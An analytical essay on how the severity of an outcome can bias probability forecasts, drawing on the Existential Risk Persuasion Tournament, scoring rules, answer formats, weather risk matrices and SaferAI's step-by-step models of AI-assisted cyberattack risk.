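The Forecasting Research Institute used a version of these ideas in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the tournament's results on biological risks with the institute, reports that the 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* instead gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The organisers recruited many of the experts through groups that work on existential risk, so the experts are not a representative sample of their fields.

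Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. They then joined teams, debated their forecasts and compiled the strongest arguments for high, low and middling answers. The questions covered nuclear weapons, pathogens, artificial intelligence and other threats, over periods from a couple of years to the end of the century. The organisers asked about the total risk from pathogens in separate surveys rather than in the debates, because detailed arguments might have helped someone build a weapon.

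Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes bonuses for people who both wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. In pure reciprocal scoring, a forecaster gives only one number, whereas here they could honestly give 10% as their own estimate of a risk and 1% as their prediction of what others would say. Separating the two numbers removes the pressure to conform, but a bonus for predicting others' forecasts doesn't directly reward an honest estimate of the risk itself.

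At the end of the tournament, the median expert gave a 20% chance that a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and a 6% chance of extinction by then. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Few people had changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading others.

Participants who were better at predicting others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. If skill at predicting others is a sign of good judgment, this might suggest that clearer thinkers are less swayed by how terrible the outcomes are, but a simpler explanation is that participants assumed others agreed with them. If the median forecast is 1%, a person who believes 1% and makes this assumption will predict the median perfectly, while a person who believes 6% will miss it by five points, though neither knows anything about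 the others. More than half the participants were superforecasters, who tended to give low estimates, so this habit would have favoured people with low estimates of their own.

There is some evidence that this happened. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the published analysis of the tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the people most worried about AI overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk. The same people gave especially extreme answers to long-range questions, but not to short-range ones. A severity effect could produce that pattern, because people have less evidence about the distant future, so asymmetric loss should move their answers further. A sincere belief that the danger lies decades away could also produce it.

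People who gave high estimates for one threat also tended to give high estimates for the others. A tendency to inflate the probability of terrible outcomes would produce this pattern, but so would a general view that civilisation is fragile. Ezra Karger suggests the second explanation in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He also says that researchers don't yet know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low.

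A lower estimate may also be less accurate, as it was for the teams that forecast COVID-19 deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the 38 short-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so those questions don't settle whether the lower estimates in the tournament were less accurate. The organisers would have needed matched pairs to find out who was swayed by severity.

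### Bayesian truth serum and self-resolving markets

Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. Each person answers a question and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric mean of the predicted shares. Under Prelec's assumptions, people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think, so they expect it to be more common than the average prediction. An honest answer is therefore the best one when others are also honest. The proof requires many respondents who start from the same probabilities before considering their own opinions.

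The truth serum can help when people overestimate how much others will inflate their answers. Suppose 70% of respondents believe that the risk of some disaster is below 4%, but on average respondents predict that only 40% will say so. If everyone answers honestly, "below 4%" scores ln(0.70/0.40), or 0.56, and "4% or more" scores ln(0.30/0.60), or −0.69. Reciprocal scoring would have encouraged the same people to give the higher answer, because they expected it from the majority. But if the severity of the outcome has raised people's sincere beliefs, the truth serum will elicit those inflated beliefs.

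Prelec, Seung and McCoy later used the same two questions to choose between answers instead of paying for them. Suppose 40% of respondents say the risk is low and 60% say it is high. Those who say "low" predict that 30% will agree with them, while those who say "high" predict that only 10% will say "low". The average prediction for "low" is 18%, and the method selects "low" because its actual share is higher than that. It could therefore overrule a majority whose fears had inflated their estimates, provided that a minority had recognized the error. But it would also select "low" if the minority were complacent and knew that their view was unpopular, since their answers and predictions would be the same.

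Self-resolving markets, proposed by Srinivasan, Karger and Chen in 2023, score forecasts against a later forecast instead of the outcome. Traders take turns updating a public probability, and the market may close at random after each update. The final probability determines the payments to all but the last few traders, who receive a fixed fee. The last trader has seen everyone else's forecasts and so should be the best informed. If traders expect those who come after them to be honest, they do best by being honest too.

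As with reciprocal scoring, the payment arrives without waiting for the event, and a shared bias survives. Under a logarithmic score, a trader's payment for moving the probability from 2% to 6%, when the market closes at 6%, is proportional to

0.06 × ln(0.06/0.02) + 0.94 × ln(0.94/0.98) = 0.027.

With stakes of £1,000 per unit, a trader who moves the market from 2% to 6% earns about £27 if it stays there, whether it rose because of new evidence or because everyone added a safety margin. A trader who moved it back to 2% would lose the same amount if later traders restored the margin. A longer market brings in more evidence and should correct mistakes that only a few traders make, but not one they all share. The last traders receive a fixed fee, so they also have no financial reason to leave out a margin of their own.

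## Percentages, frequencies, odds and words

Changing the answer format costs less than paying forecasters or recruiting a second panel, and it doesn't require waiting for an outcome. A forecaster can answer in words, such as "unlikely", or as a percentage. They can also give a frequency, which is a count out of a stated number of cases (how many in 1,000), or odds, by supplying the X in "a 1-in-X chance". These formats can all express the same belief, but people use them differently, and some of the differences could make a severity effect larger or smaller.

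Words leave the most room for an outcome's severity to affect how a probability is interpreted. Suppose a listener thinks "unlikely" could mean anything from 5% to 35%, with every value equally plausible. If overestimates and underestimates are equally bad, the best single reading is 20%. If underestimating by one point is four times as bad as overestimating by one point, the best reading rises to 29%. Someone who hears "20%" and believes the figure has no such range to choose from.

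There is no whole percentage between 0 and 1%, so people who think a disaster is barely possible may say 1%. In *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, US adults' median estimate of the chance of extinction was 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%, and 13% of people chose exactly zero. A percentage can also express an attitude more than an estimate. Karger told Luisa Rodriguez about an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist and put the chance of AI causing human extinction at about 15%.

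Frequencies may make the harm more vivid than percentages do. "Twenty in every 100 patients will attack someone" can make people picture 20 attacks, while "a 20% chance of an attack" is more abstract. If fear raises estimates, using frequencies could make the severity effect worse.

### Words

Harris and Corner (2011) ran the cleanest test of whether severity changes how people interpret probability words. They kept the event the same and changed only its consequence. In one version an island would be lost, and in the other cliffs protected it. In all three of their studies, people gave higher numbers for the same probability phrases when the consequence was severe.

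Either asymmetric loss or politeness can explain this result. In *Tactful or doubtful?*, Bonnefon and Villejoubert argue that a patient who hears that a serious illness is "possible" may suspect the doctor of softening bad news. Suppose "possible" means a 40% chance of illness when the doctor is being literal and 90% when the doctor is being tactful. A patient who thinks there is a one in ten chance that the doctor is being tactful will estimate a 45% chance of illness. If the illness is grave and the patient puts the chance of tact at four in ten, the estimate rises to 60%. This increase comes from a reasonable guess about the doctor and doesn't depend on the patient's fear of a missed diagnosis.

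Politeness can't explain the whole severity effect, because people in the orchard experiments judged a grid themselves, with no speaker's words to interpret. Politeness matters most when a forecaster relies on what experts have said.

Severity can also influence the speaker's choice of words. *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications* found that most of the weather forecasters in the study individually tended to choose higher likelihood categories for more severe weather. If the public then reads those categories as higher still because the weather is severe, the two effects compound.

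Words also cause large errors unrelated to severity. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* pooled 24 studies and found that people took "rare" to mean a 10% risk on average, but in European medicine leaflets it means a side effect that occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 people. *Words or numbers?*, a meta-analysis of side-effect warnings, found that people who read words gave higher probabilities than people who read numbers, by about 10 percentage points for rare side effects and 35 for common ones. The severity gaps in the orchard were only three to five points, so replacing words with numbers is worth doing even if it doesn't change the severity effect.

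### Numbers that people don't take at face value

People don't always accept a stated probability, even though a number should leave no room for the severity of the outcome to affect their estimate. In the side-effect studies, only 9% to 50% of those who had read the number gave the correct probability afterwards.

Politeness also affects how people interpret numerical probabilities. In *To what extent do politeness expectations shape risk perception?*, Sirota and Juanchich (2012) ran four experiments with predictions such as a 50% probability that your stocks will lose their value. Two experiments varied whether the speaker was blunt or tactful, and two varied how much politeness the conversation called for. People who treated the number as an estimate perceived a different level of risk from those who treated it as a way of breaking bad news gently. The same thing happened with ratios such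 as "1 chance in 3". According to a later summary in *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory*, listeners who expected tact or caution adjusted both words and numbers upwards because they thought the speaker had played down the danger.

These experiments varied politeness, not severity, so they show how severity could affect the way people read a number, but not that it does. The direct evidence comes from the Ebola experiments, in which people judged the severe outcome more probable than the mild one even though both came with a numerical ratio. In the matched pairs with dice, counters and apple trees, people gave their own numbers and the results point the same way, so asking for a number instead of a word does not remove the severity effect.

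### Frequencies

Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage made the best-known case for frequencies in 1995. One of their problems concerned a woman with a positive mammogram. In the percentage version, 1% of women have breast cancer, 80% of those with cancer test positive, and 9.6% of those without it also test positive. The probability that she has cancer is

(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.096), or 7.8%.

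In the frequency version, 10 of every 1,000 women have cancer. Of these 10, 8 test positive, as do 95 of the 990 women without cancer. The chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer is then simply 8 out of 103. Across 15 problems of this kind, 16% of answers followed the correct reasoning with percentages and 46% did with frequencies.

The participants were given every figure they needed to calculate the probability. Frequencies helped because the counts already include the base rate, which leaves less arithmetic. Someone estimating the chance of a new pandemic from patchy evidence has no such calculation to simplify, so the result gives little reason to expect that frequencies would improve their estimate. The result also has no bearing on whether the severity of an outcome affects how probable people judge it to be.

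Frequencies also make the question clearer. "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" doesn't specify whose chance or over what period. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write decision aids for patients, recommends "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes" instead. The same clarity can help experts who supply the numbers. In *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013), specialists in oesophageal cancer struggled with mathematical notation, and when they had to mark several probabilities on one line from 0 to 1, they tended to space the marks neatly. The researchers then asked them to picture 100 patients with certain characteristics.

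Frequency questions are harder to answer about the whole Earth than about patients, because a doctor can picture 100 patients but it is hard to say what 100 imagined Earths should have in common. A whole number out of 100 also can't express a risk of 1 in 1,000, and raising the total to a million suggests to respondents that the risk is tiny.

Denes-Raj and colleagues found in three experiments that people judge an unlikely event less likely when its chance is given as 1 in 20 than when it is given as 10 in 200. A researcher who used a total of 20 for a mild outcome and 200 for a severe one could therefore mistake the effect of the larger total for an effect of severity.

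### Reacting to a probability and producing one

Much of the evidence against frequencies comes from how people react to probabilities they read. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally see a risk as smaller when it appears as a percentage than when it appears as a frequency. The difference can be large. In an experiment in *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, each person saw several risks of dying from the disease, either as percentages or in one of three frequency formats, and rated them on a slider from "very low risk" to "very high risk". For a 5% risk, the format accounted for about 17% of the variation in the ratings.

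Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor found in 2000 that the format also affects professional decisions. They told one group of clinicians that 20 out of every 100 patients similar to a Mr Jones would commit an act of violence, and 41% refused to discharge him. They told another group that such patients had a 20% chance of committing one, and 21% refused. They attributed the difference to frequencies evoking more frightening images.

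But in the same research, clinicians also estimated a likelihood from a patient's case summary, and their average estimates were lower on the frequency scale than on the probability scale. So a format that makes a given risk feel more dangerous can also lead people to state a lower one. Studies of how people react to frequencies therefore can't show whether forecasters should answer in them.

Clinicians also gave lower estimates when the response scale offered more options at the low end. Neither switching to frequencies nor instructing the clinicians in how to make such judgments removed this effect. The evidence about the patient was the same with either scale, so the clinicians were basing their estimates partly on the options offered.

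*Too Worried to Judge* comes closer to testing severity and format together. Colomé, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Tubau (2018) gave 143 psychology students statistics about breast cancer and high blood pressure, either as written frequencies or as arrays of 100 human figures. The students rated cancer as more severe (7.2 out of 8, against 5.9 for high blood pressure). They also rated how likely a friend or relative was to have breast cancer given a positive mammogram, and to have high blood pressure given a salty diet. The correct probabilities were 3 in 15 (20%) for cancer and 12 in 36 (33%) for high blood pressure.

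| Format | Rating for cancer (1–8) | Rating for high blood pressure (1–8) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human figures | 3.89 | 5.20 | 1.31 |
| Written frequencies | 4.39 | 4.86 | 0.47 |

With written frequencies, the students barely distinguished the two risks. This could be because cancer's severity raised its ratings, or because the students had trouble using the numbers. They did find the written version harder. The two conditions had different true probabilities, so this comparison can't separate the explanations.

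Severity and worry best predicted whether a student would recommend a mammogram, while for the low-salt diet the estimated probability mattered as well. Even if a new format produced perfectly accurate probability estimates, people might give them little weight when the outcome frightened them.

### From 2% to 1 in 30 million

The "1 in X" odds format suits rare events but is awkward for likely ones, because whole values of X give 100%, 50%, 33% and so on, with nothing between 50% and 100%. A larger X means a smaller probability, but some readers think a 1-in-700 chance is greater than a 1-in-500 chance. In a matched pair, a forecaster who made this mistake and wanted to add a safety margin might type a larger number and lower the estimate instead of raising it.

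Averaging answers given as "1 in X" can also mislead. If one forecaster says 1 in 10 and another says 1 in a million, their average probability is about 1 in 20, but averaging the two values of X gives about 1 in 500,000.

In a public survey attached to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, researchers used this format to ask 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100, from any cause and from AI. The answers were close to those of the tournament's participants. For AI, the graduates' median was 2%, compared with 0.38% for the superforecasters and 3% for the experts.

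The researchers then went back to the same pool of people with ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time people filled in X.

| Extinction by 2100 | Median percentage | Median after the examples | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
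| From AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

The drop in the estimates doesn't establish that the new method removed the influence of dread. The second survey changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so nobody can tell which caused the drop. People were also answering for a second time, and some may have taken the examples as a hint that their earlier answers were too high. The survey also had no mild outcome for comparison. If people had cut their estimates for a harmless event by the same factor of 600,000, the change would have had nothing to do with severity.

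Severity probably doesn't explain most of the drop, because it is so large. In the counter game with the £5 note, the severe version raised the odds by a factor of 1.42. Extinction is vastly worse than losing £5, but the severity effect would have to be about 38 times as large in log-odds to explain the survey result.

The percentage format alone is also an incomplete explanation. In the first survey, the public's median for AI-caused extinction by 2030 was 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000, so people did type very small percentages. The examples are therefore probably the main cause, and a follow-up supports this. Karger told Rodriguez that when the researchers removed the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. He suggests that these people may be badly miscalibrated, or may only mean that the risk is very low. In either case, they are choosing a position on the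 list, so a researcher can change their answer by changing the list.

The relation between the two risks stayed roughly the same despite the change. The median for AI was two fifths of the median for the total in the first survey and half of it in the second. People seem to have had a fairly stable idea of how the risks compared, but almost no idea of where to place them on the scale.

People disagreed at the time about how much experts and superforecasters would change their answers. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, speaking personally, thought they would change them less than the public did, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. A critic agreed but replied that the change could still be large. The public's answers had fallen nearly a millionfold, so superforecasters' answers could fall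 by a factor of 1,000 and experts' by a factor of 10,000 and still have changed less.

The critic offered those figures only as an illustration. Using them, the superforecasters' estimate for AI would become about 1 in 260,000 and the experts' about 1 in 330,000. The two groups would almost agree, and both would be far less worried.

Some evidence supports the employee. Superforecasters put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2030 at a median of one in a million, and they answered in percentages, so they didn't need an odds format to express a tiny probability. But this doesn't show that their 0.38% estimate for 2100 would stay about the same if they saw a list of examples. Karger said in 2024 that the institute had not yet tried the new method on either group.

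A better experiment would separate the format from the examples. One suggestion made at the time was to swap them, so that some people answer in percentages after seeing rare events (lightning at 0.0003%) and others answer in odds after seeing common ones (a fair die landing on five, 1 in 6). To test severity as well, everyone could estimate the chance that a falling piece of satellite lands on one particular hectare, which holds a crowded school in one version and a bare field in the other. If the rare examples reduced both estimates by the same factor, they would be acting as an anchor, a number that pulls answers towards it, whereas if they closed a gap between the school and the field, they would be removing a severity effect.

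### Comparing tiny probabilities

In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (2023), the Forecasting Research Institute and Morris set out a plan for studying very small probabilities. They write that people usually ignore very unlikely events but give them too much weight once someone asks about them. They propose a method from psychophysics, the study of how people judge quantities such as brightness. The researcher names an event with a known probability, such as a lightning strike, and asks whether the risk in question is higher or lower, rather than asking for a number.

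Three well-placed comparisons are enough to choose one of the seven tenfold bands between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 million, and the forecaster never has to decide what 0.0001% means. However, a mistake in the first comparison puts all the later ones in the wrong part of the scale. Stan Pinsent, commenting on the plan, suggested a variant that needs no knowledge of lightning, in which the forecaster gives first the order of magnitude and then a narrower range within it.

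Karger tried something similar during their interview, asking Rodriguez for the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed less than one in a million. Rodriguez then heard that the chance of dying from lightning was about 1 in 300,000, reasoned that stings were probably deadlier, and changed the guess to 1 in 70,000. Karger put the true figure at around 1 in 50,000.

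The example raised the estimate here, whereas the list in the public survey came with much lower estimates, so comparisons don't always lower answers. But this was one person answering one question, and the probability for lightning happened to be close to the right answer. Karger also described early results from a larger experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, in which some ways of asking produced more accurate forecasts of unlikely events than others. The experiment had only a few hundred participants at that point, and Karger warned that the finding might not hold.

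The Forecasting Research Institute and Morris proposed two tests of whether skilled forecasters can handle such numbers. One is whether their judgments are consistent. Someone who ranks a supervolcano above an asteroid and an asteroid above a gamma-ray burst should also rank the supervolcano above the gamma-ray burst. Pinsent's comment adds a useful check of this kind, which is to show people what their answers imply. Someone who gives a 1% chance of extinction from all biological causes and 0.8% from natural pandemics has implied that four fifths of the biological risk is natural, and may want to reconsider.

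Consistency is a weak test on its own, though, because a forecaster who multiplied every tiny probability by 1,000 would still rank the risks in the same order and give natural pandemics the same share of the total. The other proposed test, accuracy in simulated worlds where the researcher knows the true probabilities, would expose that error. The £100 quadratic rule gives people little incentive to report tiny probabilities accurately, since someone who believes one in a million but reports one in a thousand loses only about a hundredth of a penny on average. In a simulated world, the researcher can pay people for getting close to the true probability without waiting for a one-in-a-million event.

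Comparisons may not remove the severity effect, because a forecaster's dread of extinction could still lead them to judge it more likely than a lightning strike. In principle, researchers could fix this by comparing equally bad events, so that severity inflates both estimates and the errors cancel. For a risk that would kill one person, they could use another cause of death with good records. This doesn't work for extinction, because no event with a known probability is nearly as bad.

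## Asking about likelihood and badness separately

A forecaster who wants to warn people about a disaster, but can report only a probability, may raise the probability to do so. A second question about how bad the disaster would be lets the forecaster warn people without changing the probability, by answering "unlikely, but devastating."

Asking about likelihood and badness separately should help most when people inflate a probability to make others act. It helps less when they sincerely believe the inflated figure, or when they raise their estimate because underestimating the risk would be worse than overestimating it. Adding a second question doesn't remove either of those reasons.

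### The risk matrix

A risk matrix is a grid for rating an outcome's likelihood and badness separately. The World Meteorological Organization's version, developed for warnings about the effects of weather, has four rows, from very low to high likelihood, and four columns, from minimal to severe impact. The forecaster ticks one cell, and its colour, from green to red, sets the level of the warning.

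The layout implies that likelihood and badness are judged independently, so a 30% chance belongs in the same row whatever the outcome. Severe floods can still be less common than mild ones.

Liefgreen, Jenkins and colleagues (2024), in *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications*, tested this with 363 weather professionals in Southeast Asia. They described an impact of heavy rain or flooding, gave its likelihood as a range such as 20–40%, and asked participants to tick a cell in the matrix. Participants only had to find the row that matched the given likelihood, not estimate it themselves, and they had a separate column for recording how bad the impact would be.

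Overall, the forecasters still chose higher rows for severe impacts than for minor ones with the same stated likelihood, even though each of them judged both kinds.

A pilot study included 113 people in Indonesia and 37 in the Philippines. The main study had 213 participants in four countries:

| Country | People | Higher rows for severe impacts | Share of people who rated severe impacts likelier overall | Higher numbers when reading severe warnings | Endorsed raising the row when asked |
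|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 84 | Yes | 61% | At all four likelihood levels | 19% |
| Malaysia | 23 | Not detected | 52% | At the medium and high levels | 17% |
| Philippines | 32 | Not detected | 47% | Not detected | 19% |
| Vietnam | 74 | Yes | 79% | At all four likelihood levels | 32% |

The differences between countries are hard to interpret because the pilot found the opposite pattern, with an effect in the Philippines and none in Indonesia. Liefgreen and colleagues tentatively suggest that the forecasters in Malaysia and the Philippines were less affected because they weren't answering in their first language. But the Philippine pilot was also in English. In the main study, the recruitment email in the Philippines mistakenly revealed the research questions, which may better explain the result there. The Malaysian and Philippine groups were also so small that the study could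 have missed a modest effect in them.

In every country, forecasters who rated an impact as more severe also tended to rate it as more likely. This is weaker evidence, because a high stated likelihood may have made the impact seem more severe, instead of the other way round.

The main study also asked the forecasters to read warnings already on the matrix and say what percentage each one implied. They gave higher percentages for severe impacts than for minor ones in the same row. So they inflated the likelihood when reading warnings, as they had when issuing them, instead of allowing for the earlier inflation.

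Most of the forecasters rejected the practice when asked directly. The researchers showed them a warning for a minor impact with a low likelihood, and asked how they would warn of a severe impact with the same likelihood. Most moved the tick across to a more severe column without moving it up a row, and 71% said they would never move it up. How often forecasters said they would move it up had almost no correlation (0.03) with how much they had inflated likelihoods earlier. The questions were not designed as a thorough test of self-awareness, but the answers suggest that an instruction not to inflate would have little effect, because most forecasters already agree with it.

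### Why the second axis was not enough

Some of the forecasters' choices may have been reasonable. A 40% chance is high for an event that usually has a 20% chance. Severe impacts are rarer than minor ones, so a forecaster who read the rows as "high for this kind of event" would put a severe impact in a higher row than a minor one with the same probability. But Liefgreen and colleagues mention unpublished work from their group in which the effect remained when the base rate was held fixed.

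The stated ranges also left people some choice of row. Under the UK Met Office's definitions, "very low" means 10–30% and "low" means 30–50%, so a likelihood of 20–40% spans two rows. People may have chosen between them based on severity. An organisation could remove this discretion by collecting a single percentage and using a fixed rule to assign the row.

The colours are another problem because, in parts of the matrix, a forecaster who wants a stronger colour has to move the tick up as well as across. The researchers' further analyses suggest this was not a main cause of the effect. Still, whenever one warning depends on both answers, a forecaster who cares about the warning has a stake in both.

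Liefgreen and colleagues also defend inflating the probability of a bad outcome as a rational response to uncertainty, because underestimating it can do more harm than overestimating it (asymmetric loss). They add that a forecaster may instead understate the probability to avoid issuing an unnecessary red warning, which is expensive and disruptive.

But the same researchers say that well-calibrated probabilities would ideally be better, because people who receive a warning have different reasons to act. Suppose the chance of a flood is 30%. A hospital should move its patients if the chance is above 10%, and a market trader should pack up if it is above 40%. Inflating the forecast to 45% doesn't change what the hospital does, but it makes the trader pack up and lose a day's sales when the actual chance is below 40%. With a well-calibrated probability and a separate description of the damage,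 both can make the right decision.

The experiment shows that the severity effect can persist when a severity column is added. It doesn't show whether the column reduces the effect, because every forecaster used the full matrix and no group reported only likelihood. Randomly assigning forecasters to the full matrix or to its rows alone would test this.

### Hiding the consequence and splitting the roles

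A stronger method is to hide the consequence from the person who judges the likelihood. Someone who knows the whole case removes any mention of the consequences from the evidence and passes on the rest. The matched-pair experiments give an idea of how much this could achieve. People who judged the orchard with sour apples knew nothing about poison, and they gave estimates three to five percentage points lower than people who knew about it.

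Asking different people the two questions is not enough to hide the consequence. If an engineer estimates only the chance that a valve fails and a doctor estimates the harm, the engineer may still know that the valve protects a hospital ward. The engineer then has the same reasons as before to overestimate the chance of failure.

Splitting the roles also creates a new source of error. If the question doesn't define the event precisely, the two people may imagine different events, and combining their answers can give the wrong result even if both answer carefully. Suppose a valve has a 9% chance of a leak that would cost £1,000 and a 1% chance of a burst that would cost £1 million. The expected loss is £90 + £10,000, or £10,090. If the engineer correctly reports a 10% chance of "failure" and the person estimating harm pictures a burst, multiplying their answers gives £100,000. If that person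 pictures a leak, the result is £100.

The consequence is hardest to hide when the event's name reveals it, as "human extinction" does. A researcher can partly hide it by breaking the path to the catastrophe into ordinary-sounding steps and asking about each one. "Will a criminal group find an unpatched server?" is less frightening than "Will criminals shut down a hospital?", and the person answering may not need to know what the step could lead to.

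### Breaking a catastrophe into steps

If a disaster requires five steps in sequence, its probability is the product of the probabilities of each step given that the earlier ones have happened. If each of these is 50%, the disaster's probability is 0.5⁵, or about 3.1%.

Small errors compound when the steps are multiplied. If the forecaster raises the probability of each of the five steps from 50% to 53%, a gap about as large as those in the orchard, the product rises by about a third, from 3.1% to 4.2%.

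Decomposition can therefore make a severity effect worse. In the counter game with the £5 note, severity multiplied the odds by 1.42. The table compares applying that inflation at each of five steps with applying it once, to a single question about the whole disaster.

| Chance of each step | Chance of all five | Result if each step is inflated | Result if one overall answer is inflated |
|---|---|---|---|
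| 90% | 59% | 69% | 67% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 7.0% | 4.4% |
| 10% | 0.001% | 0.0047% | 0.0014% |

The method makes little difference when every step is likely, but the steps to a catastrophe are often unlikely, and then five inflated answers distort the result far more than one. In the middle row, asking about steps improves the result only if it reduces the inflation at each step by more than about 60%, measured in log-odds. Inflation might fall that much if the steps sound harmless, but a forecaster who thinks "this is the step that leads to extinction" may inflate all five answers.

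It is also easy to make the opposite error, by ignoring what success at one step reveals about the attacker. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and have a 90% chance of passing each of five steps, while the other half have a 10% chance. A randomly chosen attacker has a 50% chance of passing any one step, and multiplying the chances for the five steps gives a 3.1% chance of passing them all. But the skilled half pass all five steps 59% of the time, so the true figure for all attackers is about 30%. An attacker who has passed the first step is probably skilled, and has an 82% chance of passing the second.

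A longer chain is also more likely to leave out routes to the same disaster. Vasco Grilo, commenting on the plan by the Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, suggested splitting the question about extinction into several and guessed that the estimates would then be much lower. If they were, it could be because dread was influencing forecasters less or because they had overlooked some of the ways extinction could happen.

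### Risk models of AI misuse

The organisation SaferAI has used this approach to estimate how much AI helps criminals and hostile states carry out cyberattacks. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) divide the risk into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. They further divide the chance of success into steps, such as breaking into a network and copying its files.

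They recommend splitting a step only until an expert can estimate it. Narrow questions are easier to answer, but they exclude routes that an expert answering a broader question might have allowed for. Experts may also imagine different versions of a narrow step, so that their combined answers don't describe any attack that could really happen.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of attack. One is ransomware against small companies, in which a gang of about ten people steals a company's files, encrypts the originals and demands money. Without help from AI, the researchers estimated the yearly damage as:

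10 gangs × 200 attempts each × 6.4% chance of success × $0.8 million = $102 million.

The 6.4% is the product of the probabilities of 11 steps. The researchers gave the gang a 65% chance of spreading through the network, for example, and a 90% chance of collecting the files. They treated two of the 11 steps as almost certain. If their estimates for the other nine were each 1.05 times the true probability, the true chance of success would be about 4.1% and the damage about $66 million.

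The quantities are even less certain than the probabilities. Three estimates of the number of attempts gave 150, 350 and 400 a year. The researchers settled on 200, with a plausible range from 75 to 500. That range alone would put the damage between $38 million and $256 million.

To estimate how AI changes these figures, the researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The questions linked each part of the attack to tasks from two benchmarks, standard sets of problems for testing AI systems. An expert might have to suppose that a certain task was the hardest an AI could solve, then estimate the chance that a gang with full access to that AI would complete one step of the attack. For each answer, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop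 led by superforecasters and answered again.

Asking about ten quantities at five levels of AI ability would have required 50 estimates from each expert. To reduce the work, the researchers did not ask about steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI. An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), had linked one benchmark to a single part of an attack.

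Murray and colleagues had the same experts estimate both the probabilities and the damage, because estimating one part of an attack helps people estimate the others. This avoided the problem of the leak and the burst, but it meant that everyone judging the steps knew how the attack would end.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs and the damage per attack, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a quantity has no upper limit. The disagreement also shows a weakness of asking about badness separately. An alarmed expert can raise the damage estimate and leave the probability alone, as intended, but if someone multiplies the two, an exaggerated damage figure distorts the expected loss just as much as an exaggerated probability would.

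Murray and colleagues also asked a language model the questions, having it play five different cybersecurity experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimates implied a much larger increase in total damage, in some cases more than ten times as large. The humans may have given higher estimates because they were more alarmed, or because they knew more about how criminals work. We can't tell which, because the study had no version of the questions with a mild outcome.

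The simulated experts supplied the estimates for all nine kinds of attack. In seven of them, the best AI available in October 2025 increased the expected damage. In the other two, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies, it appeared to reduce the damage. This was partly because the original estimates allowed for a small chance of very high values, and the simulated experts often replaced them with narrower, more even ranges, which lowered the average. A change in how an estimator expresses uncertainty can therefore look like a change in risk.

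A small experiment suggests that reviewers can catch large errors in individual steps. Murray and colleagues secretly altered three of the 12 probabilities that a cybersecurity expert was due to review, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. Reviewers would find it harder to notice if all 12 were slightly inflated, because no single figure would stand out.

Researchers could test whether severity affects estimates by adding a harmless version of the attack, in which a company hires security testers to break into its own network. One group of experts would estimate the probability that a criminal gang would succeed at each step. Another group would do the same for hired testers with the same skills, tools and time, working on the same network. If the first group gave higher probabilities, the criminals' intentions would be affecting estimates that should depend only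 on the network's defences and the attackers' abilities.

The damage question needs as much care as the probability question. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use a similar model to compare AI companies' safety thresholds, with illustrative values of their own. Their baseline is an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year (range $100 billion to $1 trillion), including spending on defence but not stolen intellectual property. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 totalled $16.6 billion. Two experts who agreed completely about cybercrime could therefore give damage figures 30 times apart if one counted global costs and the other reported losses. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too thin to support any number.

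### Exceedance curves

Multiplying probability by harm gives an expected loss, which does not distinguish steady damage from rare disaster. An attack that costs $100 million every year has the same expected annual loss as one with a 1% chance each year of costing $10 billion. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount.

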